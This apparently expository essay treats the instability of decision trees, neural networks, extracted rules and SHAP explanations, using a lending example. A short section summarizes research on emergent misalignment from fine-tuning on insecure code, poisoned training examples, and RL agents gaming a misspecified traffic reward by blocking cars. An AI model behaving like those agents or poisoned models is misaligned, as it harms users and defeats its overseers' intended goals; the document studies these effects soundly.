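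If two trees are equally accurate in the long run, more data doesn't make the choice between them more stable. Any lead one has over the other is due to chance, and as the sample grows, the typical lead grows at the same rate as the effect of deleting a fixed share of the records at random. Removing a random 2% of the records reverses the trees' order about 4.5% of the time, whatever the sample size, and removing 10% reverses it about 10% of the time. Two measurements that nearly always agree can therefore keep replacing each other in a tree even when the dataset is very large.

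Depth also makes a tree more sensitive to single records, because each split leaves fewer records for the next one. With 1,000 records and ten levels, the last level can have up to 512 groups, or about two records in each. In such a small group, one record can easily decide which question looks best. Hara and Yoshida suggest this as a reason for their results on the cod-rna dataset, where the greedy trees had ten levels and tended to be less accurate than more stable ones. The program may have been choosing questions that fitted a few records by chance.

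A deeper tree also has more questions that can change. A full tree with three levels has seven questions, and one with five levels has 31. If each question had a 95% chance of staying the same when the data changed, independently of the others, the whole tree would stay the same about 70% of the time with three levels and 20% with five. In practice, the questions are not independent, because a change at the top affects everything below it. Questions near the bottom are also based on fewer records, but a change there usually affects fewer people.

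More data can also produce a deeper tree if the only limit on splitting is a minimum number of records per leaf. The upper questions are then chosen using more records, but the lowest ones may be chosen using as few as before. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) reports that greedy trees became larger and much more accurate on real datasets as the number of records grew. As a lender collects more records over the years, the first few questions in its tree could therefore stabilize while the last ones keep changing.

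Limiting the depth or requiring larger leaves makes trees more stable but can make them less accurate. When Cavus raised the minimum leaf size, leaf regret fell sharply, but the predicted probabilities became steadily worse. *Optimal Survival Trees* points out that a tree with only one split may use the same split every time and still be inaccurate if the data require three levels.

A greedy program can keep choosing the wrong splits even as it gets more data. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* tests this with artificial data generated from trees with three levels. When the researchers limited the greedy program to a fixed depth, the features and cut-offs it chose eventually stopped changing as they added data, and its accuracy stopped improving. An exact search could still find a better tree of the same depth.

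## How neural networks respond to small changes and to chance

When a decision tree changes, we can usually find which question was replaced and which records caused the change. A neural network instead computes its answer from a long list of numbers, called weights, and one extra record shifts nearly all of them slightly. Two networks can also differ when the data and the objective are the same, so we have to know how much networks vary by chance before we can attribute a difference to a change in either.

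### How training can amplify a tiny difference

Training usually starts from random weights. The program takes a small batch of records, calculates the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a short step the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through all the records, and training may take hundreds of epochs.

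Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is (w² − 1)²/4. The loss is zero at w = 1 and w = −1, with a peak between them at w = 0. The gradient is w³ − w, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each step near the peak multiplies w by about 1.1. If one run starts at 0.000001 and another at −0.000001, they reach about 0.1 and −0.1 after 120 steps and end at 1 and −1, both with a loss of zero.

If the loss were w²/2, each step would multiply w by 0.9, and any difference between two runs would shrink. Simple linear models have a bowl-shaped loss like this. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed one starting weight of a linear image classifier by the smallest amount the computer could store. After training, every test prediction was the same as without the change. When they added a single hidden layer, which turns the model into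 a small neural network, the same change made the accuracy vary from run to run.

### A change of one bit

Summers and Dinneen's main experiment used a 14-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They trained it twice with all the same random choices, but in the second run they changed the last binary digit of one weight. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

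After one epoch, the accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points. After three epochs, one network was right on 41% of the test images and the other on 31%. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate.

They then repeated the experiment 100 times, changing a different weight each time, and compared the results with ordinary training. In ordinary training, the starting weights, the order of the records, the random cropping and flipping of images and some low-level arithmetic all vary between runs. The table includes results for other networks and datasets:

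| Task | Disagreement after a one-bit change | Disagreement with everything random | Standard deviation of accuracy with everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 14 layers | 10.6% | 10.7% | 0.26 points |
| Small photographs, 18 layers | 4.7% | 4.8% | 0.18 points |
| Large photographs (ImageNet), 18 layers | 20.6% | 20.7% | 0.10 points |
| Handwritten digits | 0.30% | 0.56% | 0.05 points |

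In the first three rows, changing one bit caused nearly as much disagreement as varying all the random choices together. The change had a smaller effect on the handwritten digits, which the network classified with about 99% accuracy. In a word-prediction test, changing one bit again caused about as much disagreement as varying all the random choices.

Anything that alters the weights even slightly, including a different order of the same records, can cause about the same amount of variation. It therefore makes little sense to ask which random choice is responsible.

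### When the runs separate

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied how long this extreme sensitivity lasts. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it and slightly altered the copy's weights. They then trained both versions with the same batches and random choices, so only the alteration could cause any later difference.

To compare the finished networks, they blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. They define the barrier as the largest rise in loss above a straight line between the two networks' own losses. In the one-weight example, the halfway point between 1 and −1 is 0, where the loss is 0.25, so the barrier is 0.25. A barrier near zero suggests that both runs ended in the same valley of the loss.

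Changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier. The same change had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only a very large change, 10% the size of the starting weights, still produced a barrier.

A barrier could be an artefact of unit order, because reordering a network's units does not change its outputs. Kwok and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching the units of the two networks, but the barriers remained. They conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions, although a better matching method might reduce the barriers.

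The one-weight example is only a rough guide to these networks. If small differences simply multiplied at each step, the distance between the two sets of weights would grow exponentially, but Kwok and colleagues found that it did not. They leave open what causes the divergence instead.

Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let the random choices differ. The final accuracies still varied nearly as much as when the choices differed from the start, which seems to contradict the finding that sensitivity fades early. But their networks received different random choices for the remaining 450 epochs, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one alteration and then kept everything the same. The studies also used different measures. Two networks in the same valley can still give different answers on individual cases, so a lender couldn't conclude from a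 low barrier that they make the same decisions.

Many organisations start with a network pre-trained on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own records. Kwok and colleagues found fine-tuning far more stable than training from random weights, but longer pre-training did not always help. In one family of language models, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two of the five language tasks. The researchers suspect that this version had fitted its original data too closely, but they did not test this.

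### Is the variation harmless?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of the variation in accuracy between training runs does not reflect differences in the quality of the networks. He trained the same image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The average accuracy on 10,000 test images was 94.42%, and the best run was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

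He then divided the test images into two halves to see whether some seeds were really better. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Choosing the seed with the highest test score would therefore barely improve accuracy on new images.

The explanation is that each network's errors are close to independent of one another. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Under independence, the variance of test accuracy is

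(1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + ε₂(1 − ε₂) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)]

where εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i and n is the number of images. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The small excess shows how much the networks differ in accuracy on the whole population of similar images. Since √(0.149² − 0.145²) is about 0.034, that true variation is tiny. Jordan's own estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.033 points.

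For yes-or-no decisions, Jordan derives a simpler formula. It assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that if 30% of them predict default for certain applicants, about 30% of those applicants do default. If the true accuracy also barely varies, then

variance of the test error ≈ error rate / 2n

With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 test loans, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. A lender's test error could rise from 10% to 11% after retraining even though the new network is as good as the old one.

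Calibration also implies that the disagreement rate between two seeds, averaged over all applicants, equals the error rate, a result that Jordan credits to Jiang and colleagues. Among applicants for whom a share q of runs predict default, calibration means that a share q do default. A randomly chosen run is therefore wrong about one of these applicants with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), and two runs disagree with the same probability.

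This held roughly for Summers and Dinneen's first network, which had an error rate of 10% and a disagreement rate of 10.7%. It was less accurate on ImageNet, where the error rate was about 28% and the disagreement rate about 21%. It failed badly for the Catalan scoring systems described earlier, which were wrong about 35% of people but disagreed on only 9%. So a lender has to measure the disagreement rate rather than infer it from the error rate.

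Jordan's argument is convincing if only overall accuracy matters. It does little to reassure an applicant whose case resembles the image that 36.2% of networks classified correctly, because the outcome then depends largely on the random seed.

He also found two exceptions. When he fine-tuned BERT-large, an older language model, on 3,668 pairs of sentences, the true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points between runs, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. The other exception occurred when the test population differed from the training data. The accuracy of a thousand ImageNet networks varied by 0.034 points on ordinary photographs, but by 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. A lender that moves into a new market could therefore find real differences between networks that performed equally well on its old customers.

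### Separating an effect from chance

Suppose a lender corrects some old records, retrains its network and finds that 11% of decisions have changed. If two networks trained on the same records with different random seeds give different decisions in 10.7% of cases, the corrections may explain little of the change.

The lender can separate the two by training several networks on each version of the records. For a given applicant, let p be the probability that a network trained on the old records refuses the loan, and q the probability for the new records. Then

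disagreement between an old and a new network = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

average disagreement within the two groups = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (p − q)², so the excess over the chance baseline is the square of the change in the applicant's probability of refusal.

Because the difference p − q is squared, a small excess in disagreement between the groups can matter. If the disagreement rate is 10.7% within each group and 11.7% between them, the average of (p − q)² is 0.01, so the typical shift in an applicant's chance of refusal is 10 percentage points.

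A claimed change in accuracy also has to be larger than chance is likely to produce. Jordan's BERT-large runs had a standard deviation of 2.24 points on the test set, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.24 × √2, or about 3.2 points. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only for a gap of more than 6 points. For BERT-base, a gap of 2.2 points would be enough. With ten BERT-large runs on each side, the required gap between the averages falls to about 2 points.

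### What one record does

Black and Fredrikson observed leave-one-out unfairness in deep networks trained on real data, meaning that the decision about one person depended on whether another person's record was in the training data. Some of these networks had nearly the same error on new cases as on their training data.

Fixing the seed isolates the effect of a record less well in a network than in a tree. Deleting a record changes at least one batch, and therefore changes the weights by more than a single bit. If Summers and Dinneen's result carries over, a deletion early in training acts much like a new seed. If the retrained network is in effect a fresh draw, then for the image that 36.2% of Jordan's networks classified correctly, the probability that deleting a record changes whether the answer is right is 2 × 0.362 × 0.638, or 46%. The probability would be the same for almost any deleted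 record, however irrelevant to the image.

An applicant whose decision flips in this way may still have a complaint, but no particular stranger's record was responsible.

Most individual records probably have little effect on the overall result. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* cites research in which large networks still trained effectively after a large share of the less important examples were removed.

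Retraining a network without each record in turn would take too long, so researchers use approximations called influence estimates. Most of these use a record's gradient to estimate how removing the record would change the loss on a chosen case. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, found that three well-known methods gave inconsistent answers from run to run. In one test, they trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping the order of two examples of the same class between runs. An example received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

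People use these scores to decide which records to delete. If the same record looks harmful in one training run and irrelevant in the next, deleting it may not improve the next model. Panda and colleagues therefore measure a record's influence by how easily one can distinguish the distribution of training results with the record from the distribution without it.

The average effect of removing a record is not enough to decide which record to remove. Panda and colleagues give the example of two suspect records. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point one time in ten, so the average gain is the same. Someone who trains one network would do better to remove the first, but someone who trains 20 and keeps the best has an 88% chance of getting the full point from removing the second.

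To rank records anyway, they express influence as a single number, μ. Detecting a record with influence μ is as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single draw came from, when both have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart. If we accept a false alarm 5% of the time, we would detect the record's presence about 6% of the time with μ = 0.1, barely above the 5% we would get by guessing, and about 91% of the time with μ = 3.

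Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. Panda and colleagues instead collect evidence from the many steps within one run. At each step, they measure how closely the gradient of a batch matches the gradient of the test case, with and without the record in the batch. If the influence of one step is μ, the influence of k such steps is at most μ√k. Over 10,000 steps, an influence of 0.01 per step could add up to as much as 1.

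They report that their method gave more consistent scores than the older methods and reliably found poisoned examples that steered the opinions of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. The shortcut assumes that the steps are nearly alike. Kwok and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because a small change in the first steps can have far more effect than the same change later.

### What a narrow set of examples does

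The effect of a single training record may be too small to distinguish from chance, but a few thousand records that share a pattern can change how a network behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples whose answers contained code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

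The control experiments matter more here than the headline figure. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning alone did not cause it. The effect also did not appear when the examples contained the same flawed code but the user had requested it for a security class. The two sets of flawed-code examples differed mainly in the users' requests, yet the models trained on them behaved very differently on unrelated questions.

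Models that saw only 500 distinct examples of insecure code, repeated to keep the amount of training the same, gave harmful answers much less often than models that saw more distinct examples. The insecure code pushed the model in a consistent direction, whereas changing one bit leads to a different network with about the same overall performance.

### Changing the reward

An early study of reinforcement learning showed that behaviour can change abruptly when the reward leaves something out. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on rewards that only approximated the intended goal. In a traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the average speed of the cars. Small networks behaved sensibly, but beyond a certain network size, the controlled cars began to block others from joining the motorway, which kept the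 average speed high. The reward was the same throughout, so the abrupt change came from the learner becoming more capable.

Rewarding a language model for correct answers can weaken a skill that the reward does not cover. In results that Xu discusses, Fu and colleagues trained four models to solve mathematical problems, then checked whether the answers also followed instructions on things such as format and length. One model's rate of correct answers rose from 13.59% to 28.39%, but the share of its answers that followed every instruction fell from 15.95% to 10.48%.

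For the smallest model, that share fell only from 10.00% to 9.52%. The percentages fit a test of 420 questions, which would make this a difference of two answers, compared with 23 for the other model. Chance could easily explain so small a difference. However, all four models got worse at following instructions, which is better evidence than any one of the small declines.

Xu also ran an experiment that was closer to a small change in the objective. He started with a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-weight model that handles text and images, and used reinforcement learning to train it on three kinds of request: safety, human values and general tasks. A separate reward model scored the answers to each kind.

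Model-1 and Model-2 used the same training requests in the same proportions, but Xu slightly modified the safety reward model for Model-2. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but its training data left out about 200 requests that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. After each change, results differed greatly on tests of safety and human values that did not resemble the training data. Xu calls the Model-2 result strong evidence that small changes in a reward can shift a policy.

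His account of the experiment mentions no repeated runs, different seeds or error bars. Without them, we can't tell how much two runs of Model-1 would have differed. The two comparisons also aren't independent, because both use the same run of Model-1. If that run was unusual by chance, Model-1 would appear to differ from both other models.

The training setup suggests that the chance variation is modest. Training started from a pre-trained model and used a very low learning rate, and Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning is usually more stable than training from scratch. Xu also reports that a second software framework produced comparable training curves and final performance, though he gives no figures for how close they were.

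But there are also reasons to expect real differences between runs. Reinforcement learning adds more randomness because the model's answers during training are randomly sampled. The tests also differed from the training data, and Jordan found real differences between seeds under that condition. Xu himself says that variation between runs is common in practice.

The experiment therefore shows that models trained with nearly the same rewards or data can behave very differently, but not that the modified reward or the missing requests caused the difference. Training each version several times would settle whether they did, but that would be expensive for models of this size.

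Even a confirmed effect would not fully test Xu's theory, which uses tied actions to explain why optimal policies can jump. A full test would also need to measure how far the modified reward model's scores moved and whether the competing answers had nearly equal scores before the change. Xu also chose the 200 missing requests because they lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the rewards for being helpful and for avoiding harm may conflict, so they are not a random sample.

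## Why rules extracted from another model vary

Extracted rules can change when someone retrains the model they describe, but also when that model stays exactly the same.

### Where variation enters

An extraction has four steps:

1. Choose the trained model to describe (the source).
2. Generate a sample of cases (the queries).
3. Record the source's answer to each query.
4. Fit a tree or rule list to the queries and answers.

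Extracted rules can vary because of the source model, the queries or the rule learner. Training the source model with a new seed changes some of its answers. Drawing new queries changes the counts behind each split, just as a new batch of loans would. The rule learner's settings and random choices, such as the order in which it tries equally good splits, can also change the rules.

The kind of rule learner matters too. Guidotti and Ruggieri trained 50 models of each kind on each of ten datasets and compared the features they used. Linear models were the most consistent, and decision trees were among the least. This is partly because two of the three linear methods give some weight to almost every feature, so their models automatically use nearly the same features. The models in this study learned from recorded outcomes rather than another model's answers, but extraction involves the same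 choices of features, cases and learner.

Different rules can copy the same model with equally high fidelity. Suppose the source model rejects every applicant who meets at least two of three conditions: a missed payment, a low income and a short job tenure. A tree that copies it exactly can test any of the three first, and then either of the other two in each branch. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 trees, each with five tests and perfect fidelity. Someone who sees only one of them may conclude that the condition it tests first matters most, although all three count equally in the source model.

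Smaller trees can also differ in their decisions. If each tree can test only one condition, and all eight combinations of conditions are equally common, a tree matches the source on 75% of queries whichever condition it tests. Two trees that test different conditions disagree about half of the applicants.

### How many queries make a split repeatable

In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) measured how much extracted rules vary when the original model stays fixed. They trained one random forest on each of eight datasets, then extracted 100 trees from it, each with at most five questions on any path. For each extraction, they queried the forest on new inputs, nine times as many as there were training records. On five of the datasets, all 100 trees were different, even though trees of this kind agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of cases.

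Their remedy is to generate more data, which extraction allows and ordinary learning usually doesn't. A lender can't produce more past loans, but it can query the source model about as many artificial applicants as its computers can handle. At each point in the tree, the program of Zhou and colleagues makes small random changes to real records and queries the source model about the results. It then finds the split with the lowest Gini impurity and estimates, for each alternative split, the probability that the alternative would have a lower impurity in a fresh sample. If these probabilities add up to more than a chosen limit (10% in the experiments), the program generates more queries. It stops at 500,000 queries and uses the split that has the lowest impurity at that point.

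The number of queries needed depends on how close the splits are. Suppose that two splits differ in score by 0.005, and that the difference on a single query has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average difference over n queries has a standard error of 0.5/√n. To separate the splits at the 95% level, the gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors, so

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.005)² ≈ 38,400

With that many queries, an extraction picks the worse split about 2.5% of the time, and two separate extractions pick the same split about 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues show that the gap in Gini impurity behaves like a simple average over queries in large samples, although Gini impurity itself isn't one.

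A gap of 0.0005 requires a hundred times as many queries, or about 3.84 million, because the gap is squared in the formula. If the program stops at 500,000 queries, it picks the worse split about 24% of the time, and two extractions choose different splits about 36% of the time.

The calculation treats the gap as known. In practice, the program sees only the gap in its own sample, which may be too large by luck. The test in *Approximation Trees* therefore allows for sampling error in both the current sample and the next one:

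n > 2Z²σ² / d²

Here d is the observed gap, σ is the standard deviation for a single query, and Z is 1.645 if the lender accepts a 5% risk that a second sample reverses the order. For the same gap of 0.005, the formula gives about 54,100 queries.

Adding queries where the choice was close made the trees much more repeatable, though not on every dataset:

| Dataset | Different trees in 100 extractions, fixed number of queries | Different trees, queries added as needed | Extractions that gave the most common tree, queries added as needed |
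|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate simulations | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

The depression data contained only 836 people's answers to 88 questions, but a single split could still require 500,000 artificial respondents. The most common tree used at most five questions per patient and agreed with the forest 90% of the time.

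Psychiatrists could screen patients with that tree alone. Zhou and colleagues point out that they could then reasonably present the tree as the explanation of its own predictions, even if chance partly determined its shape. But someone who uses the tree to learn about the forest needs the tree to be reproducible.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extended the test from single splits to whole candidate models, including rule lists. They kept a forest fixed and repeated each extraction 100 times. On breast lesion data, the most common three-level tree appeared in 44 extractions with 1,000 queries, and in all 100 when the program could use up to 100,000. For lists of up to three rules, the count for the most common list rose from 21 to 94, but a different list became the most common.

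These counts ignore cut-offs, so two trees count as the same if they test the same features in the same positions, even if one splits at a radius of 16 and the other at 17. Depth also limits the method. For trees with seven levels on a breast cancer dataset, the extra queries seemed to add no stability, because too many different trees matched the forest almost equally well.

### What more queries cannot fix

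If two splits describe the source model equally well, no number of queries will break the tie. In the example with three conditions, all three possible first questions tie exactly, so which one appears depends on the rule learner's random choices.

More queries also can't remove the variation that comes from retraining the source. Suppose split A leads by 0.0005 in one forest, and split B leads by 0.0005 in another forest trained with a different seed. With a few thousand queries, extractions from the two forests would often agree by chance. With tens of millions, they would almost always differ, because each would choose the split that leads in its own forest. Zhou, Xu and Hooker note that only more training data can reduce this variation, and neither paper tests how much a new forest changes the extracted tree.

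*Approximation Trees* uses the uncertainty in the forest's predictions to decide when to stop splitting. Statistical theory gives an estimate of how much those predictions would vary with different training records. If the predictions within a group differ by no more than this estimate, another split may only describe noise. In 500 simulated datasets where one split was enough, all but three trees made that split, and none made another. On real data, the trees reached their maximum depth before this rule stopped them. The rule can prevent splits that describe noise, but another forest might still lead to a different tree.

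The choice of queries can also make extraction more stable in ways that mean little for real cases. Zhou, Xu and Hooker drew each feature independently, which made extraction more stable for three-level trees but produced combinations of values that rarely occur in real patients. They warn that the differences between candidates may then lie in combinations that doctors are unlikely to see. A lender could likewise get a repeatable tree because of how the source model scores combinations that no real applicant has.

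### Scores for a single decision

A rule set extracted from a whole model is a global explanation because it covers every case, while a local explanation covers one decision. Two widely used local methods, LIME and SHAP, score each feature by how much it raised or lowered the source model's output for one person. These scores rank the features but don't form a rule, so the next applicant can't use them to predict their own result.

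LIME generates variations of one case, records the source model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to those predictions. In an example from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), the source model gave a customer a default probability of 1, and LIME's simple model gave 0.99. This close match doesn't make the explanation unique, for the same reason that high fidelity doesn't make a tree unique.

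SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a result among the players who produced it. Here, the players are the features. To estimate what the source would predict without a feature, SHAP fills in values from a background sample of other people.

Take a source that refuses applicants who have both a low income and a large loan, and an applicant who has both. In the background population, 33% have a low income, 35% have a large loan and 10% have both. If the program knows neither feature, the refusal rate is 0.10. If it knows only the income, the rate is 0.35, and if it knows only the loan, the rate is 0.33. If it knows both, the rate is 1. Each feature's score averages its effect when it comes first and when it comes second:

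income = ½ × (0.35 − 0.10) + ½ × (1 − 0.33) = 0.46

loan = ½ × (0.33 − 0.10) + ½ × (1 − 0.35) = 0.44

Income leads by only 0.02. When the program uses a random sample of 100 people as its background, the loan comes out ahead more than a third of the time. The same applicant can therefore get a different main reason for the refusal from the same source model, depending on the sample.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this on real data by holding each trained model fixed and running SHAP five times with different background samples of 100 records. For a neural network trained on a credit dataset of 45,000 people, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairwise comparisons between runs. Choosing the background more carefully reduced this to 32.0%.

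The problem was much smaller on the German credit data, where the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs with the same kind of network. The paper opens with an applicant from this dataset whose top three features changed completely between two runs, but such a change must be unusual there.

Using cluster averages as the background nearly removed the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on the larger credit dataset, the top three features differed substantially in 89% of comparisons from those calculated with all the training records, against 6% for random samples. The cluster averages describe a different population, so an explanation can be repeatable without making the comparison the lender wanted.

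### Two hundred language classifiers

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) tested how much retraining alone changes an explanation. For each task, they fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model, varying only the random seed. They kept copies with statistically similar accuracy and selected texts to which all of these copies gave the same label. They scored each word's relevance with a deterministic method, so any variation came from the models. To measure stability, they correlated each model's word scores with the average scores of the others.

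In one task, every sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the label. The correlation was close to 1, since almost all the relevance fell on the name in nearly every model. In another task, "John" marked one class and a random word replaced it in the other. For the class without "John", the correlation fell to about 0.7. If all pairs of models have about equally correlated scores, 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between two single models.

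Part of this drop probably comes from the scoring method, which can give relevance only to words that are present. The models may all have relied on the absence of "John", which the method cannot show. But explanations also differed on real texts. They were more stable for sorting astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for sorting news reports from opinion pieces, a task that depends less on distinctive vocabulary.

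The study concerns word scores, so it doesn't show how much extracted rules would change. When rules are fitted only to a model's yes-or-no answers, two models that answer every query alike produce the same rules, given the same rule learner and seed, even if they work differently inside. But models that agree on real texts or applicants may still disagree on artificial queries, so their extracted rules may differ.

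### Imitating Amazon's recommender

Outside auditors often can't send new queries to the model they are auditing. The news site The Markup audited Amazon's product recommendations by training an imitation model on listings collected from Amazon's website. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the audit with five imitation models, whose test accuracy ranged from 69% to 72%.

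SHAP ranked Amazon's own brands as the most important feature in The Markup's model, followed by product reviews. It gave the features different importances in a random forest with standard settings and the same 69% accuracy. Amazon could therefore dispute a finding from one imitation model by pointing to another that predicts equally well.

Two of these models, each with an error rate of about 30%, could disagree on up to 60% of cases. The differences in importance could therefore come from different predictions or from different ways of reaching the same predictions.

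Rawal and colleagues use the result to argue for their own method, which scores each feature by how much it helps predict Amazon's recorded outputs. The method also ranked Amazon's brands first, but gave more weight to whether Amazon itself sold the product. It avoids a separate imitation model but still fits a formula to a sample of outputs, so a different sample or type of formula could change its scores too.

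### When the rules should change

Extracted rules can change and still be correct. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) lists faithfulness to the model and consistency across models as separate properties, and the two can conflict. Suppose a lender's old forest relied mainly on income and its new forest, which is equally accurate, relies mainly on job tenure. Faithful rules for the two forests should differ, and an extraction method that returned identical rules for both would misdescribe at least one of them.

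A lender can vary one thing at a time to tell a change in the source model from noise in the extraction. Hwang and colleagues do this for SHAP by using separate seeds to train the model and draw the background sample. On two small datasets, retraining the model usually changed the explanations more than redrawing the background sample, but on two large ones redrawing the sample changed them more.

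For rules, the lender can repeat the earlier comparison for retrained networks, this time with several rule sets extracted from each source, to see whether noise alone explains the change. The lender can also test the old and new rules on fresh queries that neither extraction used. Suppose the old rules matched the old source on 94% of queries. Here are two possible results against the new source:

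| Possible result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Changed source | 82.0% | 94.0% |

In a near-tie, the old rules still describe the new source about as well as the new rules do, so we can learn little about the source from the new wording. If the old rules match only 82% of the new source's answers, the old and new sources must differ on at least about 12% of queries, because a rule set's fidelity can't fall by more than the share of answers that changed.

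A version of the 2d condition follows from the same limit. If the two sources disagree on 1% of queries, no rule set's fidelity changes by more than one percentage point, so a rule set that led all its rivals by more than two points is still the best description. The lender can see which applicants the retraining affected by putting the same queries to both sources and looking at the 1% that get different answers.

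## Methods that make learned rules more stable, and their price

If retraining keeps replacing a lender's rules, the lender can change the learning algorithm. Some methods stabilize the decisions, and others stabilize the written rules. A method that does one may do little for the other, so the lender has to know which kind of change is causing trouble.

### Averaging many trees

Bagging draws many bootstrap samples from the records, trains a tree on each and combines the trees' predictions by voting. A random forest does the same but also limits each split to a random subset of features.

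Suppose that 60% of the decision trees a lender could learn from its records would lead to a certain applicant being refused. Two trees picked at random disagree about this applicant 48% of the time. A majority vote of 101 trees results in refusal about 98% of the time, so two such votes disagree only about 4% of the time. If the trees are evenly split, two votes still disagree half the time, so voting doesn't help.

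This calculation covers a second run on the same records with a new seed. Bagging also limits the effect of deleting a record. About 37% of the bootstrap samples leave out any given borrower, and the lender could have grown the trees from those samples without that borrower's record. Deleting the borrower therefore changes the vote only to the extent that these trees vote differently from the rest. A vote can't depend heavily on many borrowers at once.

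The statisticians Jake Soloff, Rina Foygel Barber and Rebecca Willett proved a limit of this kind for any learner whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. For a given applicant, if the lender trains enough trees,

average squared change in the vote share ≤ about 0.43 / n

where the average covers the n possible deletions. With 1,000 records, the typical change is at most about two percentage points. An applicant with 60% of the votes for refusal gets a different decision only if the share falls by ten points, and at most 43 of the 1,000 deletions can do that. The limit holds however unstable the individual trees are.

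Averaging often improves accuracy too. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) reports an error of 0.29 for a single tree and 0.20 for a random forest on the German credit data. Error here is 1 − AUC, where the AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen bad loan a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing produces an error of 0.5.

With a forest, the lender loses the readable rule set. Bénard and colleagues estimate that one prediction by a forest takes about 10,000 operations, too many for anyone to follow as a reason for a refusal. The lender could extract a tree from the forest, but that tree may vary.

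*Improving Stability of Decision Trees*, by Last, Maimon and Minkov, raises the same objection to combined models and tries to make a single tree more stable by giving the learner fewer choices. Its program uses the same feature for every question on a given level, and chooses that feature by looking at all the groups on the level together. A tree with three levels then involves three choices of feature instead of up to seven. The program also splits a group only if chance alone would produce such a useful-looking split less than 0.1% of the time. With 100 records, a yes/no question has to reduce the entropy by at least 0.078 bits to pass. The paper reports that these trees were more compact and more stable than combined models, with reasonable accuracy.

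The test removes questions that fit a few records by chance, but it can't determine which of two good questions to use. In the earlier example of 100 borrowers, splitting on income reduces the entropy by 0.28 bits and splitting on job tenure reduces it by 0.26. Both splits pass the test easily, and deleting the same borrower as before still makes the reduction from tenure larger.

### Keeping the rules that recur

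SIRUS, the program of Bénard and colleagues, uses a forest to find rules instead of to make predictions. It works in five steps:

1. Divide each feature's values into ten equally large groups, and allow only the boundaries between them as cut-offs.
2. Grow thousands of trees, each from a random sample of the records and with random limits on the features.
3. Treat the conditions leading to each point in a tree as a rule, and calculate the share of trees that contain it.
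4. Keep the rules whose share exceeds a threshold, and drop any that add nothing to more frequent ones.
5. Average the outputs of the remaining rules.

The fixed cut-offs let rules from different trees match. Without them, one tree might split a fare at £10.50 and another at £10.60, and the program would count them as different rules. Forests usually have around 500 trees, but SIRUS typically grows ten times as many. It stops adding trees when a second run on the same records would return, on average, 95% of the same rules.

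Bénard and colleagues illustrate the method with records of 887 passengers on the *Titanic*, of whom 39% survived. SIRUS returned seven rules, each giving one survival rate for the passengers who meet its condition and another for everyone else. One rule gives 19% for men and 74% for women. Another gives 95% for women in first or second class and 25% for everyone else.

To test stability, the researchers divided the records into ten parts and trained SIRUS ten times, leaving out a different part each time. On average, two of the resulting lists shared five to six rules. SIRUS had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for a forest.

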